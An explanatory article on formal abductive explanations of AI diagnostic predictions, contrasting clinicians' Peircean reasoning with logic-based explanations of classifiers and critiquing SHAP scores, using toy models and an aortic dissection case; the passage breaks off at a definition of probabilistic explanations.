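# Abductive explanations for AI predictions in clinical medicine, and the case for explanations that experts can review

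## How clinicians and predictive models reach a diagnosis

An abductive explanation of an AI prediction is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction and includes no unnecessary facts. In clinical medicine, the facts might be a patient's symptoms, age or blood results, and the prediction is usually a diagnosis. Researchers compute these explanations to find out whether a diagnostic model relies on the same findings as a doctor would. The subject is part of a wider debate about clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. People disagree about whether anyone should act on such a prediction without reasons that a qualified person can check.

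The word "abductive" is much older than the software, and in medicine it already had another meaning. It described how doctors think.

### From findings to a disease

*The logic of medical reasoning* (Pietarinen and Stanley, 2025) describes a man of 54 who feels severe chest pain for the first time in his life while walking downstairs. The emergency team first suspects acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attack, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. They give him morphine and order blood tests and an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor then hears a soft heart murmur. An urgent scan shows that his aorta, the body's main artery, is enlarged, and the diagnosis changes to aortic dissection, a tear in the aorta's inner layer that lets blood force its way between the layers of the wall. His family history includes vascular Ehlers–Danlos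 syndrome, an inherited weakness of connective tissue.

The team nearly made a common mistake. *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which doctors had misdiagnosed 562 of 1,663 dissections, most often as coronary syndrome. This mistake is dangerous because the standard early treatment for coronary syndrome includes two drugs that hinder clotting, and these can kill a patient whose aorta has torn.

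Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician of the late nineteenth century, coined "abduction" for the step the team took when it heard the murmur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives the pattern. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect A. Here C is sudden pain with a murmur, and A is a torn aorta. The conclusion is only a suspicion, which in Peirce's account is then tested using the other two kinds of inference, deduction and induction. The team would deduce what else should be true if A is true (a scan should show an abnormal aorta), then use induction to judge A by how those predictions turn out.

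Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for a later step, also called inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) reports the view that this is the main form of reasoning in medical diagnosis, and contrasts it with inference from frequencies alone. For example, if 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then one can infer that she probably speaks both without explaining anything about her.

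Inference to the best explanation is limited to the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best of these may be only "the best of a bad lot". This matters in an emergency department, where a heart attack may well be the best explanation on the list if no one thinks of dissection. Clinicians guard against this with a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could account for the findings, ordered by likelihood and urgency. For acute chest pain, the list should include three potentially fatal conditions, according to *Sequential Helical–Axial–Helical Triple-Rule-Out CT Angiography*: coronary syndrome, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and the group of aortic emergencies that includes dissection.

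The list of possible diagnoses comes mostly from the doctor's memory. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, hold that doctors store diseases as "illness scripts", which link the conditions that make a disease likely, the fault in the body, and the resulting signs and symptoms. A script for aortic dissection might link high blood pressure or a family history of weak connective tissue to a tear in the aortic wall, and the tear to sudden severe pain. The first cues from a patient bring one or more scripts to mind, usually without conscious effort, and the doctor then compares what each script predicts with what the patient has. In their example, a young woman holding the left side of her head brings migraine to mind. If the doctor then finds a fever, which doesn't fit migraine, a script for brain abscess also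 comes to mind and slower, more deliberate reasoning begins. According to this theory, experts differ from novices in what they know and how they have organised it, not in general problem-solving skill.

Scripts help doctors work quickly but can also mislead them. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* examined 98 aortic emergencies among some 630,000 emergency visits in southern Sweden. Doctors initially missed 16 of the 98. ECG changes suggesting that too little blood was reaching the heart muscle appeared in 43% of the missed patients and 15% of those diagnosed at once. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with doctors seeing a striking ECG, thinking of the heart-attack script, and not looking for other causes.

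### What a classifier does instead

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as heart attack or no heart attack. Its inputs are features, single items of information such as an age, a symptom or a test result. Developers have a program learn the link between features and class instead of writing it by hand. They give the program the records of past patients whose class they know, and it adjusts a formula until its outputs closely match the known classes.

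Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, built such a model for patients with chest pain. FAST-NSTEMI estimates the probability of one type of heart attack, the type that lacks the most recognisable ECG sign. The version for use on arrival takes the blood level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), age, sex, the time since the pain began, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and a few ECG findings. It passes these through a series of small decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no splits, perhaps on troponin and then on age, and ends in a number. The model adds the numbers to a total, z, and turns the total into a probability:

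p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. During training, each new tree reduces the errors that the earlier trees left.

Now put the man of 54 into this model. It would take his age, his sex, the time since he was on the stairs, his blood results and his ECG, and it would return a percentage. The murmur would have no effect, since no feature records it. Neither would his family history. Nor could dissection come out as the answer, because the model has no such class. A low probability would be correct and would leave the doctor no nearer to the aorta. A high one is possible too. According to *Clinical Interpretation of Serum Troponin in the Era of High-Sensitivity Testing*, one study with sensitive tests found raised troponin in 61.2% of patients with a dissection of the ascending aorta, the part nearest the heart. (This man's tear was of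 the other type, for which the figure may differ.)

Two cardiologists diagnosed every patient in the training data from the full medical records, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The model reproduces these later diagnoses from a handful of early measurements, and does so rather well. At a hospital in Heidelberg that had supplied none of the training data, the arrival version scored a patient with this type of heart attack higher than one without it 91% of the time. But a doctor still needs to check its positive results. When Champetier and colleagues compared their approach with the guideline procedure at that hospital, 62.9% of the patients the model flagged had the heart attack, versus 68.4% of those flagged by the guideline procedure.

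Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, describe clinicians and predictive models as different kinds of function. Clinicians diagnose at once when a patient has decisive findings, and gather more information when those findings are absent. Their rule is therefore a partial function, which gives no answer for some patients, while a classifier is a complete function and returns an answer for everyone.

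Ban and colleagues' own model, for example, has only two classes, dissection and coronary syndrome, because they designed it for the confusion in the case of the man on the stairs. In 317 later patients at the same hospital, it separated the two almost perfectly. A patient with a clot in the lung has neither disease but would still get a score on that two-way scale. The score might well be high, because clots also raise D-dimer, the blood marker that pushes the score towards dissection.

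The same model shows how an association can be useful without representing a cause. With the other features held fixed, diabetes divides the odds of dissection by almost nine. Diabetes may protect the aorta in some way, or it may only mark out people who are prone to coronary disease, the only other diagnosis in the model. Ban and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The model works equally well either way, because its formula contains only the association.

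Sometimes the difference affects the answer. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, imagine an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so it correlates with these symptoms, but it is unlikely to be causing them. A good doctor would propose something like angina. They also recall a real case in which hospitals treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively, and fewer of those patients died. A model trained on the records would learn that asthma is protective. Models can also rely on accidental patterns in images. A researcher interviewed in *Causality in digital medicine* describes neural networks that used bandages in photographs of skin as evidence about cancer.

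Richens and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy is lost when a model diagnoses by association alone. They queried one statistical model of diseases and symptoms in two ways on 1,671 written cases. The usual, associative query ranks diseases by their probability given the findings. Their causal query ranks a disease by, for example, how many of the patient's symptoms one would expect to disappear if the disease were cured. The associative query was right 72.52% of the time and the causal query 77.26%, while 44 doctors averaged 71.40%. So association alone was about as accurate as an average doctor on these cases. The causal query helped most with rare diseases. The distinction between the two queries still applies, but the figures are limited evidence of how accurate current systems are, because they come from written cases and date from 2020.

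### Two meanings of "abductive"

In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of work on language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) found that some researchers use "abduction" to mean inventing hypotheses, while others use it to mean choosing among hypotheses already given. They trace this inconsistency to Peirce, who described abduction in both ways at different times. In both uses, a hypothesis is a claim about the world, such as the claim that a patient's aorta has torn.

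Sonna and Grastien use "abductive explanation" in a different, formal sense, to mean a set of input facts that entails the model's output. Suppose a troponin level as high as this patient's and one particular ECG change would together make a model predict a heart attack, whatever his age, sex and other results, and that neither fact would be enough alone. Those two facts are then an abductive explanation of the prediction. Such an explanation is called abductive because, in logic-based AI, abduction means finding assumptions that, added to a theory, entail an observation. Here the theory is the model and the observation is its output.

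A doctor's best explanation is always provisional, because a new finding such as a murmur can make another diagnosis more likely than a heart attack. A formal abductive explanation, by contrast, still holds when the remaining features change, because those changes cannot alter the model's output. But this guarantee applies only to the model. Raised troponin and an ECG change might guarantee the prediction "heart attack" for a man whose aorta is tearing, in which case the explanation would describe the model correctly but the diagnosis would be wrong.

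Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) refer to both senses in *Diagrammatization*. They built a system for heart sounds that proposes several possible murmurs and tests each against the recording, which is Peirce's procedure. They also mention "abductive explanations" derived from formal logic, which they find too mathematical for people without technical training.

### What arrives with the prediction

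FAST-NSTEMI's developers have published its code, but they write that its internal logic is "not entirely transparent" to the emergency doctor. A model made of hundreds of small trees may be open to inspection and still be impossible to follow at the bedside. Such models are called opaque, or "black boxes", because their users, and sometimes their developers, cannot tell how the inputs led to the output. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes models that a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree, from methods that extract an explanation afterwards from a model nobody can follow.

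Such methods produce several kinds of display. A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Champetier and colleagues used a method called SHAP for this, and the first troponin level ranked highest in their arrival model. A saliency map marks the parts of an image, such as a scan, that most affected the output. A similar-case display shows past patients who resemble the present one. Combi and colleagues describe a system that predicts whether breast cancer will return and supports its prediction with comparable cases. Written reasons are in ordinary language and now often come from a language model. They may be the reasons a person would give, with no reliable connection to how the output was produced.

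The tools available to clinicians in 2026 vary as much as the displays do. For suspected heart attack alone, Champetier and colleagues list three earlier calculators, all proprietary, and offer FAST-NSTEMI on two public web pages for testing. Ban and colleagues released their model as a web calculator and a phone app. Sonna and Grastien say clinicians find the reasoning of deep neural networks and large language models hardest to assess, and Salimi and colleagues report growing use of language models in research on complex diagnosis. A tool can be available without being in routine use, and Champetier and colleagues say their own model still needs large studies in working emergency departments.

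They also warn of automation bias, in which doctors may follow the model's output in place of their own judgement, even when it is wrong. For the man on the stairs, a high probability of heart attack could appear on the screen before anyone had listened to his chest. It would match the first script that came to the doctor's mind, and the drugs that could kill him would be within reach. What would the doctor need to see beside that number before deciding whether to give them?

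## What a formal abductive explanation is and how it is computed

An abductive explanation is a short list of the facts about a patient that determined the model's output. The doctor could see this list beside the number. A toy model, small enough to check by hand, shows how researchers define and compute such an explanation.

The model takes four yes-or-no features of a patient with chest pain and adds up points for those that are present.

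| Feature | Points if present |
|---|---|
| Raised troponin (T) | 3 |
| Pain on exertion (E) | 2 |
| Abnormal ECG (A) | 1 |
| Smoker (S) | 1 |

The model predicts disease if the total score is 4 or more. Suppose a patient has raised troponin, pain on exertion and an abnormal ECG, and does not smoke. The patient's total is 6, so the model predicts disease. Listing the whole record as the explanation would include facts that made no difference to the prediction. For example, with a normal ECG the total would still have been 5, which is enough for the model to predict disease.

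### The definition

Write k for the classifier, v for the patient's record and c for the predicted class, so that k(v) = c. Now pick some of the features and call that set X. The set is sufficient if every possible input that agrees with v on the features in X also gets the class c:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then k(x) = c

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a sufficient set of features a "weak" abductive explanation. The set is an abductive explanation proper if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient.

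For the patient above, {T, E} qualifies. If we fix raised troponin and pain on exertion and let the other two features vary, the four possible inputs have totals of 5, 6, 6 and 7, and the model predicts "disease" for all of them. Both features have to stay in the set, because a patient with only raised troponin would score 3 and a patient with only pain on exertion would score 2. The set {T, A} also qualifies, since raised troponin and an abnormal ECG total exactly 4, but {E, A} does not, because those two findings total only 3.

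"Every possible input" here means every combination of feature values, whether or not any real patient has it, a point that matters later.

The definition requires that no smaller set inside X be sufficient. If X has 20 features, 20 checks are enough to confirm this, even though X contains more than a million smaller sets. Each check removes one feature and tests whether the rest are still sufficient. Fixing extra features can never break a guarantee, so if any smaller set inside X were sufficient, X minus some single feature would be too, and one of the 20 checks would reveal it.

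An abductive explanation contains no unnecessary features, but it isn't always the shortest one possible. If the patient had also smoked, the total score would be 7 and there would be four abductive explanations: {T, E}, {T, A}, {T, S} and {E, A, S}. The last has three features instead of two, but none can be removed, because any two of them score at most 3. Researchers call all four sets "minimal" and reserve "minimum" or "smallest" for the shortest.

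The definition also assumes that the model predicts a class, but many clinical models, including FAST-NSTEMI, return a percentage. One solution is to choose a cut-off and explain why the patient fell above or below it. Another is to treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, as *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) does for numerical outputs. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, a set of facts would explain a prediction of 70% if it kept the output between 60% and 80%. The choice of cut-off or tolerance affects the explanation. For example, if the toy model predicted disease at 3 points instead of 4, raised troponin alone would be a complete explanation.

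### Two routes to the same idea

Marques-Silva traces the recent work to two teams that started independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, started from the logic of yes-or-no functions. A Bayesian network classifier calculates the probability of a class from probabilistic links between variables, and answers "yes" if the probability reaches a threshold. They observed that such a classifier, whatever its internal arithmetic, assigns a yes or a no to each combination of feature values. In logic, a combination of values that guarantees a "yes" and contains nothing superfluous is called a prime implicant, so they called their explanations prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. Other papers call them "sufficient reasons".

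Their main example is a classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and there are three explanations, each a set of features that is enough for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and passing the exam; and a first application, passing the exam and good grades.

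To find these sets, Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a chart of questions that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input. In their diagram for a pregnancy classifier with three tests, a reader starts at the urine test, follows the branch for its result, and continues until reaching "yes" or "no". Known algorithms can then extract the prime implicants from the diagram. But the diagram may become enormous as the number of features grows. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) extends this method to classifiers with more than two classes.

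An abductive explanation depends only on which prediction the model gives for each input. In the toy model, pain on exertion carries twice the points of an abnormal ECG, but exchanging the two never changes a prediction. A patient with raised troponin reaches 4 points with any one of the other three findings, and a patient without it needs all three. The extra point for pain on exertion therefore has no effect on any prediction, so no abductive explanation will reflect it.

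In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) use logic-based abduction, treating the model as the theory and its prediction as the observation. They write the model as logical constraints. Each hypothesis states the value of one patient feature, such as "troponin is raised". A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the model and, together with it, entails the prediction.

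The consistency requirement is always met here. All the hypotheses are true together in the patient's record, so no selection of them can contradict the model. Unlike a suspected torn aorta, each hypothesis is a fact already entered in the record, and the only open question is which of these facts are enough to explain the prediction.

Perhaps for this reason, some have objected to the name. Létoffé and colleagues report an "emergent controversy" over whether these explanations are a case of logic-based abduction. They settle the formal question by translating a classifier and a patient into a corresponding abduction problem.

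### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues worked on one prediction at a time, without needing a diagram of the whole model. They used a solver, a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

To test whether {T, E} is sufficient, one gives the solver the patient's values for T and E and requires the opposite prediction:

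T = 1, E = 1, and 3T + 2E + A + S ≤ 3, where A and S may each be 0 or 1

No values of A and S produce the other prediction, because the total is always at least 5. The solver's failure to find a solution proves that {T, E} guarantees the prediction. With only T fixed, the solver finds a solution with E, A and S all at 0 and a total of 3. That solution is a counterexample, an imaginary patient who has the same troponin result as the real patient but gets the other prediction. The test is the same for a neural network, but the list of constraints is far longer because it has to describe the calculation in every unit.

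The deletion algorithm repeats this test. It begins with all the features fixed at the patient's values and frees one of them. If the solver finds a way of completing the record that changes the class, the algorithm restores the feature. Otherwise the feature stays free. Then the next feature has its turn, until none is left. In the order S, A, E, T, the run for the patient above goes like this:

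| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | T, E, A | 6 | S stays free |
| A | T, E | 5 | A stays free |
| E | T | 3 | restore E |
| T | E | 2 | restore T |

The result is {T, E}. Now start with E instead, and then free S, A and T:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | T, A, S | 4 | E stays free |
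| S | T, A | 4 | S stays free |
| A | T | 3 | restore A |
| T | A | 1 | restore T |

This time the result is {T, A}. Both answers are valid, and nothing in the definition favours one over the other.

One pass, with one solver run per feature, is enough because a restored feature never becomes dispensable later. In the first run, freeing E broke the guarantee while T was still fixed. Later steps can only free more features, which cannot bring the guarantee back. Marques-Silva traces the procedure to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work.

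Whoever runs the algorithm chooses the order in which features are freed, and this choice can determine whether the explanation is useful to a reader. Ignatiev and colleagues showed this with a network that distinguished handwritten digits, such as a 1 from a 3, in images of 784 pixels. When they freed the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation kept the bottom part of the image. It was logically correct, but they conceded that it gave no reasonable hint of why the network had recognised the digit. When they freed the pixels far from the centre first, the explanation was concentrated where the digit was.

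A hospital could do something similar by freeing the least informative features first, so that the findings doctors care about stay in the explanation wherever possible. This would make explanations easier to read, but it could hide that the model doesn't need those findings. For this patient, an order that protects pain on exertion will give {T, E}, and a doctor may well approve of it. The same model would have predicted disease without the pain, but only another order reveals that. A separate test is therefore needed to check whether a model can do without findings that clinicians consider decisive.

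To measure how short the explanations for medical records are, Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks on several public datasets and ran the deletion algorithm on every record.

| Records | Features | Average length, deletion algorithm | Shortest and longest | Average length, smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 8.1 | 3 and 13 | 7.1 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 6 and 19 | 9.4 |

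In each collection, at least one patient's explanation needed every fact in the record. The averages are not very encouraging either, since a doctor would still have to read eight findings out of 13. Finding the smallest explanation would remove only another one or two features, and it takes more computing.

Abductive explanations can also shorten the output of models that people already regard as readable. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree for positions in noughts and crosses. In one case the path through the tree includes five tests, but the only abductive explanation contains two of them. There is no general limit to how many superfluous tests a path can include. A short decision tree is still much easier to follow than a neural network, but the path through it is not always the best account of why a patient got a prediction.

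### Contrastive explanations and duality

A doctor might also want to know what would have had to be different for the model to predict no disease. A contrastive explanation gives one answer. It is a set of features Y such that changing values within Y, and leaving the rest of the record alone, can change the class. As before, the set must have nothing to spare. Formally, Y has to satisfy this condition:

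there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i outside Y, and k(x) ≠ c

For the patient with a total of 6, a normal troponin result would lower the total to 3, so {T} is a contrastive explanation. Removing only the pain leaves 4, and removing only the ECG finding leaves 5, so neither is enough. Removing both leaves 3, so {E, A} is the only other contrastive explanation.

Because {T} is one of these sets, a wrong troponin result alone could have caused the prediction, and a doctor with doubts might repeat the blood test. A misread ECG alone could not have caused it. Changing the troponin value in the record would change the model's output without affecting the patient's heart, so the sets are not treatment advice.

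The two kinds of explanation determine each other. For this patient they are:

- abductive: {T, E} and {T, A}
- contrastive: {T} and {E, A}

Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. To share an element with both {T} and {E, A}, a set needs T and either E or A, so the minimal hitting sets are {T, E} and {T, A}. To share an element with both {T, E} and {T, A}, a set needs either T or both E and A, so the minimal hitting sets are {T} and {E, A}.

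To prove this, suppose an abductive explanation shares no feature with some contrastive explanation. Then one could keep every feature in the abductive explanation fixed, change those in the contrastive explanation, and get a different class. This is impossible, because fixing the features in an abductive explanation guarantees the class. Conversely, suppose a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation but does not guarantee the class. Then some input agrees with the patient on that set and gets a different class. The features on which that input differs from the patient must include a contrastive explanation, and none of them are in the set, which contradicts the assumption.

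*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this duality from known results about contradictory sets of constraints. Marques-Silva traces those results to Raymond Reiter's theory of how to diagnose faulty devices. In Reiter's theory, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given how the device behaves. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the behaviour, so it must include at least one component from every conflict. Applied to a classifier, the theory treats each feature as a component that is working when it has the patient's value. The behaviour to account for is a prediction other than the actual one. The minimal conflicts are then the abductive explanations, and the diagnoses are the contrastive ones, so "diagnosis" here means what would have to change in the patient's record. Marques-Silva admits that this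 translation is somewhat artificial.

Duality helps with computation because one kind of explanation is sometimes easier to find than the other. For a decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives an efficient way to list all the contrastive explanations, from which one can work out the abductive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues used hitting sets to find the smallest abductive explanation, and the same patient can illustrate their method.

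The search starts with no findings fixed. The solver finds a counterexample, meaning an input that gets the prediction "no disease", such as a patient with none of the four findings. That patient differs from the real one in T, E and A, so any explanation must contain at least one of those three. The search next tries {E}, and the solver finds a patient with pain and an abnormal ECG but normal troponin, who scores 3. This patient differs from the real one only in T, so any explanation must contain T. The next candidate, {T}, meets both requirements, but the solver finds a patient with raised troponin and nothing else. That patient differs in E and A, so any explanation must also contain at least one of those. The search then tries {T, E}, and it ends because the solver finds no counterexample. Each candidate was as small as the known requirements allowed, so no shorter explanation exists.

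### Features in all, some or none of the explanations

A prediction can have several abductive explanations. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature necessary if it appears in all of them, relevant if it appears in at least one, and irrelevant if it appears in none. For the patient with a total of 6, raised troponin is necessary and smoking is irrelevant. Pain on exertion and the abnormal ECG are relevant but not necessary, because an explanation needs only one of them.

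Huang and colleagues prove that a single test shows whether a feature is necessary, meaning that every explanation contains it. The feature is necessary if freeing it alone, with the rest of the record fixed, can change the class. T is necessary because freeing it lets the total fall to 3, while E is not, because freeing it lets the total fall only to 4. The test is the same as checking whether the feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, as {T} is. Most models have no such shortcut for relevance, but duality helps here too, because a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one.

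A feature's status can change from one patient to the next under the same model. For the patient who also smokes, the explanations are {T, E}, {T, A}, {T, S} and {E, A, S}. No feature appears in all four, so raised troponin is no longer necessary. Smoking, which was irrelevant before, is now relevant. Since the other three findings reach 4 without troponin, a mistaken troponin result could no longer overturn the prediction.

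A finding can be formally irrelevant to a prediction and still matter clinically. Consider a patient with raised troponin, no pain on exertion, a normal ECG and no history of smoking. The total is 3, so the model predicts no disease. The only abductive explanation is {E, A, S}, the three absent findings, because together they keep the total below 4 whatever the troponin level. The raised troponin is formally irrelevant because changing it to normal could only lower the total. The explanation is correct about the model, but it would be dangerous for a doctor to treat it as a summary of the patient, because it lists three reassuring findings and omits the worrying one.

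Feature attribution can give a different impression of which features matter. SHAP estimates how far each feature moves the expected output when a patient's features are revealed one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If "disease" counts as 1 and "no disease" as 0, and all 16 combinations of findings are equally likely, the exact scores for the patient with a total of 6 are 5/12 for raised troponin, 1/12 each for pain on exertion and the abnormal ECG, and −1/12 for not smoking. Not smoking therefore appears to count against disease as much as the abnormal ECG counts for it, although this patient's smoking status could not have changed the prediction.

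Létoffé and colleagues call scores of this sort misleading. They also construct a small decision tree in which one feature guarantees the prediction by itself but gets a score of zero, while two irrelevant features get nonzero scores. Their criticism assumes that a feature is important exactly when it belongs to some abductive explanation. The score of −1/12 is still useful to a researcher who wants to know how far not smoking shifts the model's output on average. But a doctor deciding about one patient is more likely to think it means that smoking would have strengthened the case for the prediction, when the model would have predicted "disease" either way.

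A doctor can also misread an abductive explanation if it is the only one on the screen. From {T, E}, the doctor can tell that raised troponin and pain on exertion were enough for the prediction, but not that the troponin was necessary and the pain wasn't. To learn that, the doctor would also need to see {T, A} or the contrastive explanation {T}.

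## What the logical guarantee covers and what it leaves out

An abductive explanation is a rule about the model that holds without exception. For the patient in the toy example, the explanation {T, E} gives the rule "if troponin is raised and there is pain on exertion, this model predicts disease". Anyone with a copy of the model can test the rule by looking for an exception, and a single one would refute it.

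The rule describes only the model, so it holds even when the model is wrong, as it might be about a man with a torn aorta. The listed facts also need not cause the disease. For a model trained on the pneumonia records that Richens and colleagues discussed, "has asthma" could be part of a correct explanation of why it predicts survival, even though asthma does not protect the lungs. Some facts that determine the output, such as a bandage in a photograph of skin, may mean nothing to a doctor.

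### How attribution scores differ

Most clinical tools that explain predictions use feature attribution instead, and SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, using the weights as the features' scores. Neither LIME nor SHAP gives a condition under which the prediction is certain to stay the same, so no single patient could prove a score of 0.3 wrong.

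Anchors, a later method from the same researchers as LIME, differs from LIME in naming a set of features as enough for a prediction. But it tests the set on a sample of inputs instead of proving that no exception exists. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, checked the sets Anchors produced for 100 images from each of three collections. The sets were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of small colour photographs. For the rest, slight changes to pixels outside the set could change the predicted class.

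Attribution scores can also put features in the wrong order. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no findings. The model answers "yes" only if finding 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. When all four are absent, the answer is "no", and adding finding 2, 3 or 4 alone would change it to "yes". Finding 1 is irrelevant, because while the other three are absent the answer is "no" with or without it. The only abductive explanation is therefore {2, 3, 4}. Yet the exact Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give the irrelevant finding the largest score in magnitude, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

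This happens because the scores are averages. Of the 16 possible inputs, three get a "yes", so the average output is 3/16. All three lack finding 1, so revealing that finding 1 is absent raises the average to 3/8, and finding 1 gets credit for the increase. It gets similar credit whenever at least one of the other findings is still hidden. Once the other three are known to be absent, finding 1 makes no difference, but that is only one of the cases averaged into its score. *The Explanation Game* (2025) makes the general point that inputs with no bearing on a prediction still enter the expected values, so changing the model's output on those inputs can change the scores arbitrarily.

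Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant models with four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the model's 16 possible inputs. Across all the models, this happened for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature had the top score for about one input in 630. The counterexample is therefore not an isolated case, but the count gives equal weight to every model, including many that no one would train, so it doesn't show how often a clinical model would behave this way.

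Létoffé and colleagues quote a practical defence of SHAP based on its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, which answers the point about citations but not entirely the one about effectiveness. SHAP scores could help researchers find a useful blood marker in data from thousands of patients even if they misrank the features in some individual predictions.

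A more serious objection is that SHAP and abductive explanations measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean either is at fault. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* by proving that the minimal changes that would alter a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature. But these minimal changes are contrastive explanations, and duality already implies that contrastive explanations contain only relevant features. The proof makes their idea of importance more intuitive but isn't independent evidence for it, so which measure is better still depends on the question being asked.

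### Repairing the scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) examined whether a different definition could keep the useful properties of Shapley values and avoid these failures. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues described in 2026, a set of features has the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Features are added to the set one at a time, and a feature's score is the share of all possible orders in which adding it makes the set sufficient.

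For the toy patient with a total of 6, a set is sufficient if it contains raised troponin and either pain on exertion or the abnormal ECG. The corrected scores are 2/3 for troponin, 1/6 each for the pain and the ECG, and 0 for not smoking, which SHAP had scored at −1/12. This definition always gives irrelevant features a score of 0 and relevant features a positive score.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 datasets. They measured how well the two rankings of the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 and 0.70 for two decision trees, 0.20 on a set of heart-scan measurements, and 0 on handwritten digits. The choice of definition therefore matters a good deal in practice, although the experiment didn't test which ranking would help a doctor more. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency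 only against a sample of inputs, so "sufficient" means that the sample contained no exception, which is a much weaker claim.

How developers record a feature also affects the scores. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into bands can change the rank of age, and that someone could choose the bands to manipulate that rank. Abductive explanations also depend on such choices. If developers record age as a band, such as 60 to 69, a guarantee that includes age covers the whole band. If they record it as a single number, such as 64, the guarantee covers only patients of that age.

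### Patients who could not exist

The exact definition covers every combination of feature values, including male and pregnant. If the model would change its prediction only for a record like that, the explanation still needs an extra feature to exclude it. A contrastive explanation may likewise describe a change that could never happen.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) adds background knowledge to the calculation as rules about which combinations of findings occur. Suppose every patient with raised troponin in a hospital's records also has at least one of the toy model's other three findings. Without this rule, {T} is not an explanation, because a patient with raised troponin and no other finding scores 3. The rule excludes that patient, so {T} becomes a complete explanation. {E, A} is no longer a contrastive explanation, because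 removing both findings would leave raised troponin alone, which the rule excludes.

The new guarantee holds only for patients who fit the rule. For example, a non-smoker with a torn aorta could have raised troponin, a normal ECG and pain unrelated to exertion. The explanation would imply that the model predicts disease for anyone with raised troponin, but the model would predict no disease for this patient. Yu and colleagues extract their rules automatically from a dataset, which could easily lack a rare but real combination. They also report which rules each explanation used, so a doctor can reject a doubtful one.

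### Shorter explanations at the price of certainty

Even without impossible patients, explanations can be too long to take in, as Ignatiev and colleagues found when they needed eight of 13 heart-disease features on average. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, shorten them by accepting a small share of exceptions. They choose a threshold δ between 0 and 1 and look for a set X that meets this condition:

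Pr( k(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X ) ≥ δ

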